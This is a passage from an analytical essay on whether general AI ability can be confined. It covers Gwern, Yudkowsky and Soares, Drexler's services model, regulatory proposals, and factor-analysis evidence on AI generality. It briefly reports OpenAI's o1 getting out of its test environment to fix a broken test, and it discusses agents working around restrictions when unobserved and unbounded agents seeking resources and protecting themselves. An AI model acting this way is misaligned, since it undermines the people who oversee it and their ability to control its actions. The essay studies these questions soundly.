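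Part of the case is economic, because human checks limit the gains from a faster model. If a model takes two minutes to draft a reply to a customer and a pharmacist takes two minutes to check it, even an instant model could only double output. Once drafting takes ten seconds, the check accounts for 92% of the time, and each further speedup makes the pharmacist look more expensive by comparison. The check may also stop helping. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, human judgement once added a great deal, but Gwern reports that by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

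The argument also holds that a system becomes more intelligent by choosing what to examine or learn from. Suppose a medicine spoils above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. If the laboratory picks each test to halve the remaining range, it needs only ten tests. Testing temperatures at random would take a thousand or more. Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of AI, from networks that choose which part of a picture to examine to systems that choose their own training data. AlphaGo reached professional strength by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

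Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best adviser, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof also considers only scores, and a pharmacy might accept a slightly lower score in return for fewer disasters. Gwern acknowledges this, listing regulation and the fear of rare catastrophes among the things that could slow adoption.

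A bigger difficulty is that Gwern uses "action" broadly, to cover both deciding which leaflet to read next and ordering ten thousand boxes of antibiotics. Most of the gains in intelligence he describes come from choices about attention, computation and data. The pharmacy could let the system make all of those choices without giving it access to the ordering software.

### Competence, conduct and commercial pressure

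The argument is strongest as a claim about competence. A system that could halve the chain's shortages could very probably also manage a warehouse or plan an election campaign, or soon learn to. That is still well short of competence in every task. The argument also applies only to demanding, open-ended jobs. Answering questions about opening hours isn't one, and the pharmacy's first assistant is broad because a general-purpose model was convenient to buy.

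Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, about persistence, to get from what an AI can do to what it will do. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, says that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it feels anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that an AI must robustly pursue some target to complete long tasks, and that the target need not be the one the developers trained for.

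This does give a reason to expect some straying. For a system that aims to end shortages, a rule against unapproved suppliers is an obstacle, unless following the rules is also one of its goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another of the book's pages, cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But using forbidden means to do an assigned job is different from taking up another job. Ngo thought that training might make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in people. Yudkowsky expected obedience to be much harder to instil than a simple goal, though neither had a way to quantify his claim.

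*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* argues that "passivity is in tension with usefulness", and observes that many seemingly lazy people start grabbing resources as soon as they sit down to a board game. This is a weak analogy for AI, because people descend from generations of ancestors who competed for resources. But the tension with usefulness is real, and it connects to Gwern's argument.

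Commercial pressure is the best-supported part of Gwern's argument. Companies already sell agents because customers and investors want them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and Gwern's argument doesn't make that impossible, only costly. A pharmacy chain that drops the human check on its stock system has chosen to let the system do more on its own. Commercial pressure also mainly encourages less supervision of the same job. It gives the chain little reason to have the system take on unrelated tasks, such as writing cover letters.

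### What would count against it

A system trained on one field alone would weaken the claim about competence if it did hard, open-ended work in that field but had no skill it could reuse elsewhere. Researchers could test this by teaching an unrelated subject to that system and to an untrained copy of the same network. If the trained system learned no faster than the untrained copy, its competence would not come from the general skill that Yudkowsky describes. A system that designed working molecular machines and failed this test would contradict his own example.

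To test the argument, researchers would have to agree beforehand on which tasks count as hard. Otherwise, whenever a specialised system succeeded at a task, a defender could decide that the task had been easy after all, as people did with chess. Yudkowsky avoided this problem with the Riemann hypothesis by saying in advance whether he counted it as hard. Designing molecular machines is a less practical test, because by the time any AI can do it, the answer may come too late to be useful. Running a factory for a year or carrying out a long programme of laboratory research would give an earlier answer.

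Soares's view about conduct would fail if, over time, agents handled longer and longer tasks without becoming more inclined to work around restrictions, including when they had good reason to think that nobody was checking. A few well-behaved agents would not refute it, because he claims only a correlation. Gwern's prediction would fail if businesses that were free to remove the human check kept it for many years and did as well as competitors that had removed it.

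## Proposals to deliver general ability as bounded tasks

Eric Drexler agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could come to outdo people at practically any task, but he denies that one broad, goal-directed system has to do it all. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence is a property of a large collection of AI systems. Together these systems can do whatever people ask, and if there is no system for some task, existing ones build one.

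### What a service is

A service is a task done for a client, who may be a person or another program. Drexler writes that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One of his examples is translation. A system asked to translate a leaflet about antihistamines into Portuguese is finished when it delivers the translation. Knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, even at a superhuman depth, might improve its work, but Drexler sees no reason why that knowledge should give it plans for anything beyond the translation.

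He also separates learning from competence. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems in her field. AI developers routinely make this separation by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. They can pool the experience of every copy in use, train an improved version, test it and release it. As long as developers keep to this practice, a service won't learn a new kind of work while in use.

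Drexler's scheme allows for agents. A driverless taxi, for example, pursues a goal through many steps, but its task ends when it reaches the address. Drexler thinks people expect an intelligent machine to have goals beyond such tasks because the only high intelligence they know evolved in animals, which had to keep themselves alive.

### A request that no service can meet

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants something new: customers who have mixed up their pill boxes should be able to photograph a loose tablet and learn what it is. No existing service does this. In Drexler's scheme, the request would go roughly as follows:

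1. A conversational service asks what the chain wants. Should the system cover foreign tablets? What should it do when it can't decide between two? It suggests a design and revises it after hearing the answers.
2. A matching service looks for something that already does the job. It represents the task as a long list of numbers, arranged so that similar tasks get similar lists, and searches for the services whose own lists are closest.
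3. Perhaps it finds one service that sorts photographs of machine parts and another that reads tiny lettering. If either comes close enough, a development service fine-tunes it on pictures of tablets.
4. If nothing comes close, the request goes to a service that specialises in training new systems of a familiar type. This needs data and computing time, so the first answer takes much longer than usual.
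5. If that fails too, broader and more expensive research services try out new network designs, training methods and collections of data. They hand parts of this work to narrower services.
6. Other services attack the result. One hunts for tablets that the system misidentifies, and another predicts what people would object to in its behaviour.
7. The chain receives a fixed version. A monitoring service collects its mistakes for the next one.

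Drexler pictures existing services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. A request that no tile covers goes to services that build new services and, if necessary, to services that do research. Services also build and improve the builders, an arrangement he calls "loopy, not infinite". The tablet identifier only identifies tablets, and the service that trained it goes on to fill other requests, so no service needs the aim of making itself more capable.

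The collection of services can therefore learn an enormous range of tasks, while each service may be able to do only a few of them now. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in AGI. The system that produces the services is general, much as an industrial economy can make almost anything although a button factory makes only buttons. People set the scope of each service when they order it.

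Drexler's proposal to deliver general ability as bounded tasks blocks the second step of the argument against confinement, which infers that a system able to learn any task will be competent at all of them. Drexler writes that a perfectly general learning algorithm would "enable but not entail" any particular competence, because time, information and resources are always limited. The proposal also removes one reason to expect a system to stray beyond its task, since a service that has finished its job has nothing further to pursue.

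The last step, that nobody can confine such ability, still applies in a different form. As Drexler acknowledges, a collection of services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent with open-ended goals. He admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Confinement then depends largely on who is allowed to order which services. Drexler argues that few people would have a practical reason to order such an agent, because services could do the same work with less risk. He still thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it.

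### Whether the parts can compete with a whole

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) criticises Drexler's scheme for relying too heavily on specialist systems, though two years later Ngo defended capable specialists against Yudkowsky. He agrees with Drexler that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. His doubts are about what happens after that, because he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and that weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

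Some work is hard to divide among separate services. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo relied on an overall impression of them that he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. He accepts that an AGI may consist of modules, though if any useful part counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the brain. He objects to requiring that people specify the modules, or even understand them, because networks that learned their own internal organisation were already beating ones that relied on human designs.

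Drexler's report describes a 2017 translation system in which a managing component learned to send sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The system is good evidence that dividing labour is effective, but it supports Ngo's position at least as much as Drexler's, because the experts' specialities arose in training and people did not choose them. Drexler's safety measures include testing each part separately and monitoring what passes between the parts. Both work best when people know what each part is for.

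Ngo also pointed out that people use much the same faculties for most of their work. A developer can save money by merging services that need the same faculties, and can save more if the merged system learns new tasks as quickly as people do. This was a good forecast of general-purpose models, which hardly existed at the time.

Something must also decide which services to combine. To run a large project, an overseer would need broad knowledge of the world, great skill at planning, and a long time to watch its plans unfold. Such an overseer sounds much like the agent Drexler wanted to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, their main disagreement is whether it could keep up with a unified overseer. Like Gwern, Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process for efficiency. He thought this would continue until a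 merged system ran a whole firm with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others.

### Bounded work with unbounded effects

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized Drexler's report. In the online discussion that followed, one reader asked what would happen if somebody told an AI planner to make a plan to cure cancer.

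Another reader replied that Drexler would consider the request too broad, and would want people to split cancer research into narrower tasks and organisations to reserve powerful planning services for senior decision-makers. The reader added that this assumes fairly responsible organisations will develop such services first, and thought this assumption was one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

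Shah replied that a planner would count as a service because he, much like Drexler, defined a service by its bounded results, resources and time. But limiting a planner's time and computing doesn't limit what happens when people carry out its plan. The cancer plan, for example, might take an hour to write and call for experiments on a million patients. The tablet identifier only gives the name of a tablet, which has limited uses. Drexler's definition covers both, so a buyer can't use it alone to determine which services are safe to order.

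Some wishes are also hard to turn into a task with a definite result. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the report relays a worry that AI services will naturally be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks or profits, than at pursuing vaguer aims, such as giving a website's users something of real value. Drexler hopes that models trained to predict human approval will help. Even so, a collection of services could be general in principle and still serve some purposes far better than others.

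### One broad model, many limited jobs

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that general-purpose models had made part of Drexler's report outdated. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. Barnett argued that training from scratch every time is extremely wasteful when a good model is very expensive to train.

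Barnett illustrated the point with invented prices. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, 100 tasks cost $100 trillion. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 together cost about $1.1 trillion. After a long wait for the first task, automation would then spread quickly to others. The few companies able to afford a general model would supply everybody else, and a flaw in one of their models might reappear in products throughout the economy.

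Barnett still expected some specialisation, since broad models cost more to run. A translation service could use a small, compressed model, while an AI that ran a company might need as much breadth as possible. He thought Drexler's core ideas might well be right and only needed updating.

That same year, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He drew a different lesson from the change, that general ability makes it easier to fill specialised roles. He develops this in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), where he admits that he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models but maintains that the broader picture is intact. He argues that large models are becoming coordinators that direct smaller, specialised ones, which makes being a generalist a specialised job.

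Part of Drexler's case rests on the cost of training, which grows roughly with the square of a model's size because a larger model needs more computing for each word of text and also more text. The budget for one model with 500 billion weights could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together, those 10,000 would have 100 times as many weights as the single large model. Drexler says developers have mostly not done this because the people who know what a heart specialist's model should learn are in hospitals and universities, and AI companies found it easier to train one model on everything. He expects AI assistants to remove that obstacle by guiding such experts through the process.

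Drexler's best example is Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His evidence that the whole industry is moving this way is weaker. Much of it is a paragraph that Claude wrote from another AI system's research report. Drexler had not checked the paragraph, and he tells readers not to cite its details as facts.

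Around the end of 2025, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler wrote that AI development had continued in the direction he had described. He treats intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", and compares a large AI project to the way people organise a space mission. Rival models would draft plans and criticise one another's. People would choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised systems would carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and other systems would monitor the results. He accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself, but argues that high ability doesn't require such a goal.

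Practice since 2019 has matched Drexler's account of how people use AI much more closely than his account of the systems themselves. As he described, companies send fixed models millions of limited jobs, each of which ends with an answer. But in 2019 he expected developers seeking efficiency to leave out whatever a task didn't need. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. The pharmacy's assistant, however, can translate a leaflet, plan a delivery route and do algebra.

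Drexler's scheme originally called for systems with narrow competence as well as narrow goals. A translator of that kind could not be persuaded to forge a prescription, because it would lack the ability. A general-purpose model assigned to translation may well have that ability, so it has to be confined by its training, its instructions and the software around it. With today's models, the scheme therefore mainly limits conduct and permitted use.

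"Bounded" can also describe tasks of very different sizes, from answering a question about opening hours, to the days of work that Astra can do on one assignment, to a hypothetical ten-year project with a budget of a billion dollars. The longer the job, the more the system doing it resembles Ngo's overseer. Drexler recognises some of this danger in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, where he warns that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having few abilities of its own. Testing that model alone would then reveal little about what it could cause.

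### Aguirre's proposal to keep three properties apart

Drexler expects services to succeed largely because they are useful. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wants governments to rule out the alternative. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he locates the main danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties, such as AlphaFold, driverless cars, and general, intelligent chatbots that act only in response to questions.

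Aguirre would enforce this through law. He proposes caps on the computing power used to train or run a system, and safety rules that become stricter as a system scores highly on more of the three properties. Developers of systems that combine all three would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm their systems cause, even if the victim can't prove negligence.

The proposal limits permitted use, since the law would decide what people may build and run. The caps on computing would also restrict what systems can learn and do. Generality alone would remain legal, so the pharmacy could keep its very broad assistant if the assistant only answered questions.

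The best objection is that autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. Yudkowsky told Ngo that connecting a planner to the controls takes very little code, and Astra's scores on unfamiliar games depended heavily on the software around the model. A regulator might therefore approve a passive model that a customer quickly makes autonomous.

Liability gives a company good reason not to do this, but it is less likely to deter someone with a downloaded copy and no money to lose. The computing caps are the more reliable part of the plan because they don't depend on how anyone uses the model. But they measure breadth only indirectly, and as training methods improve, developers can get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

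### Suleyman's domain-specific superintelligence

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning extremely capable AI that remains in the service of people. The proposal relies on a developer's own choice to build AI this way. He favours systems that work within limits, tend to specialise in one domain and address particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He opposes building an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy.

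Taken literally, this proposal limits what a system is good at now. A medical system would be superhuman at medicine and unremarkable at everything else. The limit depends on Microsoft's decision about what to build, which Microsoft could reverse and competitors need not follow. Suleyman also wants an AI companion for everyone, and a companion that helps with whatever its owner is learning or doing can hardly be limited to one domain.

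A more serious objection is that "domain-specific" may describe the product but not the model inside it. Microsoft's leading evidence for medical superintelligence was MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it announced in June 2025, which solved about 85% of a set of very difficult published cases. MAI-DxO has a general-purpose language model play several doctors who discuss the patient and order tests. In the most successful version, that model was OpenAI's o3, which could also write software and essays.

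Microsoft's instructions and surrounding software restrict the system to medical work, and the pharmacy limits its assistant the same way. To limit the system's competence itself, Microsoft would have to build a medical system without o3's breadth, the kind of specialist that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, and accept any resulting loss of diagnostic skill.

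## Whether abilities in AI systems rise together

A company can build a medical AI without o3's breadth only if medical skill can improve while other skills don't. Yudkowsky expects one reusable skill to underlie hard work in every field, so progress in one field should bring progress in the rest. Ngo and LeCun think abilities are separate enough that a developer can improve one without much improving the others. Psychologists have debated much the same question about people for over a century, and researchers now apply psychologists' methods to AI.

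### Factor analysis, beginning with people

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He proposed a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this.

The usual measure of such a tendency is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the scores on two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if neither score helps to predict the other in this way. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for a whole table of correlations. Most of the AI studies below use it or a close relative, principal component analysis, which has four steps:

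1. Rescale every test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures how much scores differ.)
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first component.
4. Divide its variance by the number of tests. The answer is the share of all the differences in scores that this one sum explains.

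If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K. Four tests with correlations of 0.5 give 62.5%, and four with correlations of 0.9 give 92.5%. Even four unrelated tests give 25%, so a reported share is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. General factors from separately designed sets of tests have correlations above 0.95. Psychologists mostly accept this statistical pattern but disagree about its cause.

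### Krakauer's analysis of 39 models

David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, treated language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Of the possible scores, 58% are missing, largely because early models were never run on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting results on the older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the differences among those 19.

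The paper's title refers to a fall over time in the share of the variance that the first component explains. On four benchmarks, this share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four, too few for Krakauer's significance test. His comparison on all five core benchmarks is more reliable, with seven models in each period. On those benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the period ending in March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories taking different approaches, such as training some models specially for code.

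The fall has at least two other possible explanations. First, general improvement over time may have inflated the 92%. Krakauer rules this out because models hardly improve within six months, but the earlier period lasted about a year, and scores in competition mathematics were rising by about 34 percentage points a year. Second, average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, the remaining differences between them are small and depend more on chance, which lowers the correlations even if the structure of the models' abilities hasn't changed. Seven models per period are too few to determine what caused the fall.

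Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, that constraint alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. When Krakauer removes only the trend over time, all ten correlations stay positive and the first component still explains 77% of the variance. This is good evidence of a large common factor and shows little sign of a trade-off.

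Other researchers have found a common factor too. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the differences among 591 models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports 75% for eight tests in Danish. The number of factors depends partly on the tests and the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.51 and 0.43, so the factors overlapped.

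### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A standard way to build such a scale is item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, and predicts success from the difference between them. A model can then receive a score without taking every test.

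Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a score of 146 for the model, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The best score listed for any model is 173. GPT-5 mini ranked fifth of 136 models on release and has since dropped to 91st of 242. Scores on very different tests have also risen. GPT-5 mini solved 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the best score is now 96%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored 12%, and the best score is now 100%.

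Models with almost the same index can perform very differently on individual benchmarks. An xAI model from July 2025 has an index of 147, one point above GPT-5 mini's, but it solved four times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A Google model with an index of 145 scored 0% on the FrontierMath tier where GPT-5 mini scored 12%. The index is a useful summary, but it can't show that abilities have a single source, because the method assumes that one number is enough to describe each model.

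Index scores may also be a poor guide to work outside benchmarks. Some forecasters convert these scores into the length of task a model can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures from inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is probably because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and scoring, while the jobs researchers give models are messier.

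### Uneven ability in 2026

Researchers use the word jaggedness for large differences in one system's ability between tasks that people find about equally hard. TinyFish (2026) traces the related phrase "jagged frontier" to a 2023 Harvard study and relays an example from Stanford's *2026 AI Index*. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet it read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, against about 90% for people. The model had partly learned the skill, because a clock face can show 720 different times to the minute and a guess would almost never be right. ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026) therefore understates the model's ability when it remarks that a coin toss would do as well. Gaps like this can close quickly. On a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the best score rose from 12% to 66% in about a year.

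More recent evidence comes from AI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", measures how often the company's agents finish tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
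| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. EconoTimes does not say that these figures cover only tasks of two to four hours, so some of the difference may come from differences in task length. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to keep the tasks that agents would probably fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

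Agents seem weakest where success is a matter of judgement. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar weakness in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

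How jagged a system looks depends on how researchers measure difficulty for people. METR uses the time a person needs to complete a task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An AI that goes from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both increases are tenfold.

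If AI abilities share a strong common factor, models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. Each model's abilities can still be jagged, meaning that it is much better at some tasks than at others. Suppose three successive models succeed at monitoring 59%, 69% and 79% of the time, and at writing serving code 15%, 20% and 25% of the time. Every model is far better at monitoring, yet the two success rates have a correlation of exactly 1 across the models.

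### A common factor without a common ability

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that Spearman's pattern could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many independent elements, later called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

Three tests for pharmacists are enough to show how this works. Suppose that knowledge of chemistry, arithmetic and reading are entirely unrelated and vary equally among pharmacists, and that each test score is the sum of two of them:

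| Test | Chemistry | Arithmetic | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking doses | yes | yes | no |
| Ordering stock | no | yes | yes |
| Advising customers | yes | no | yes |

Any two of the tests share one of their two elements, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula above, the first component explains (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or 67%, of the differences in scores. That is more than psychologists usually find in people, even though no element is common to all three tests. A chemistry course would improve two of the scores but not the score for ordering stock.

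AI developers could produce an even larger factor without any overlap. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, though neither affects the other. Similarly, if each new model has more computing power and more data on every subject, all its scores will rise even when no skill helps any other. If these shared resources account for nine-tenths of the variance in each of three separate skills, the correlations between the skills are 0.9 and the first component explains 93% of the total variance.

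Removing the time trend, as Krakauer did, is a partial check on this explanation. It lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, so the passage of time doesn't account for most of the factor. But release date is a crude stand-in for resources, since a small company and a large one can release models in the same week with very different training budgets. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of weights in a model accounted for only about 25% of the variance in the general factor, though that figure leaves out the amount and quality of each model's training data.

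A benchmark score depends on a model's training data as well as on what the model can work out. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call it "the joint product of capacity and exposure". Reinforcement learning is also easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Abilities in those fields may rise together partly because the same training method suits them, which would also help to explain why judgement lags behind.

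Dhar and colleagues argue that a system can be broadly capable without any underlying trait called intelligence. They imagine an engineer training one robot to perform well on average across handball, badminton and polo, without assuming that "athletic intelligence" exists. The example shows that breadth doesn't require a single trait, though language models could still have one.

A shared mechanism remains plausible. A language model answers questions about chemistry and contracts with the same network, and its training rewards anything that helps with both. Progress could also spread under Thomson's account, since improving an element improves every test that uses it. If language models have a few elements that nearly every task uses, such as following a long argument, the practical result would be close to what Yudkowsky describes. Correlations between finished models can't distinguish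 these possibilities. Researchers need to train a model in one field and test it in others, as in the experiments in the next section.

### What this means for scope

The cause of the common factor hardly matters to a company buying a general-purpose model. If the pharmacy replaces its assistant's model with one that is much better at questions about medicines, the new model will probably also be better at algebra, programming and writing cover letters. This will remain true as long as developers train their models on everything at once. The cause does matter to a developer who wants to improve medical skill alone. If the skills are separate and only share a budget, the developer could spend the whole budget on medicine, but if they depend on a single underlying ability, the other skills would improve anyway.

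Even a common factor that explained all the differences between models wouldn't establish that a system can do every task. Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it can't detect an inability they all share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If every model in a study scored zero on that test, it would have no variance and would drop out of the analysis, and the common factor would look just as strong. The results also apply only to the kinds of task that the benchmarks cover, and none of Krakauer's core benchmarks involves fitting a boiler or calming an angry customer.

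The jaggedness of AI abilities is direct evidence against the argument's second step, the step from being able to learn anything to being competent at everything. It does much less to limit what a system attempts, because a model may still try tasks it does badly, such as recommending a drug dose for a ferret.

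## Whether strong narrow skill can be built without broad skill

Training experiments can show whether one skill depends on another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran several, mostly on networks small enough to study closely, to test whether a developer can train a strong specialist from scratch and whether one can be extracted from an existing general model. A coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge its users never need, such as Roman history and home cooking. A smaller system with only the coding skill might be cheaper to run, easier to check and less able to do harm.

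### A skill made of other skills

The main experiment uses parity, which is whether a row of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. A small version has six digits, each 0 or 1, and two switches, A and B. Each switch covers three of the digits, and the network has to work out which three from examples. With one switch on, the right answer is the parity of that switch's digits. With both on, it is the parity of all six. Suppose that A covers the first, second and fifth digits, B covers the other three, and the row is 1 0 1 1 0 1:

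| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | odd |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | odd |
| A and B | all six | 4 | even |

A network that can already tell whether the total for A is even or odd, and do the same for B, needs only one more rule to answer for both: the combined total is even if the two answers match and odd if they differ. Learning the combined task directly is much harder because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found five of the six digits still does no better than chance, since the missing digit reverses the answer half the time.

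The networks in the study received 64 digits and four switches as input, with each switch covering four digits. In the composite task, all four switches were on, so 16 digits mattered. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mix of the four component tasks and the composite task, with each task making up a fifth of the examples. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, most in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. More practice on the composite task can't explain the difference, because the networks trained on it alone had seen far more examples of it than most of the networks that succeeded.

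Mixed training probably helps partly because the network's first layer computes the four component parities and its second layer combines them. Consistent with this, networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 learned it at all. But they still learned it faster than networks trained on the composite task alone, so mixed training must also help in some way that doesn't require one layer to build on another.

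The experiment's "broad" training covered only four extra tasks, each a component of the fifth. The result shows that a skill can depend on its own components, but not that it depends on anything else, so it only appears to support Yudkowsky's view that hard tasks require general ability. By the same reasoning, a model that checks doses for the pharmacy may need arithmetic and reading, but it does not need to be able to write sonnets.

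The result supports Yudkowsky's view more strongly when combined with his claim that nobody can list the subproblems of a hard job in advance. If developers can't list the subproblems, they can't design narrow training that covers them. The obvious substitute is to train on everything, which is roughly what AI companies do.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

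### Cutting a specialist out of a generalist

If a system needs breadth only while it is learning, a developer could train a general model and then remove whatever the customer doesn't want. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of the network, such as individual neurons. The developer measures how much removing each part changes performance on the wanted task, deletes the least important parts first, and usually trains the remaining network further. Another method, distillation, leaves the general model intact and trains a new, smaller network to reproduce its output, including the probability the general model assigns to each possible answer.

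Michaud and colleagues tested whether each skill has its own neurons, which would make it easy to prune one skill and keep another. They trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three components and a composite, then pruned neurons to try to keep the first composite task and remove the second. Accuracy on the first task fell quickly as neurons were removed, but 1,000 steps of further training restored it. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism for it must have survived pruning. Part of the mechanism for the second task often survived too, and a little training partly restored that skill. The outcome varied with each network's random starting values, and in some networks the tasks were separate enough to remove the second and keep the first.

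Skills spread across a network because training rewards only correct answers, so the network gains nothing by keeping each skill in one place. Networks may also represent more features than they have neurons, in which case many features must share each neuron. If skills are spread out and share neurons in this way, deleting some of the neurons can't remove one skill without damaging others.

An extra penalty during training made the skills easier to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained the parity network further on the wanted task while penalising the size of each neuron's weights, so connections that did nothing for that task shrank towards zero. They could then delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill no longer came back, however many they deleted.

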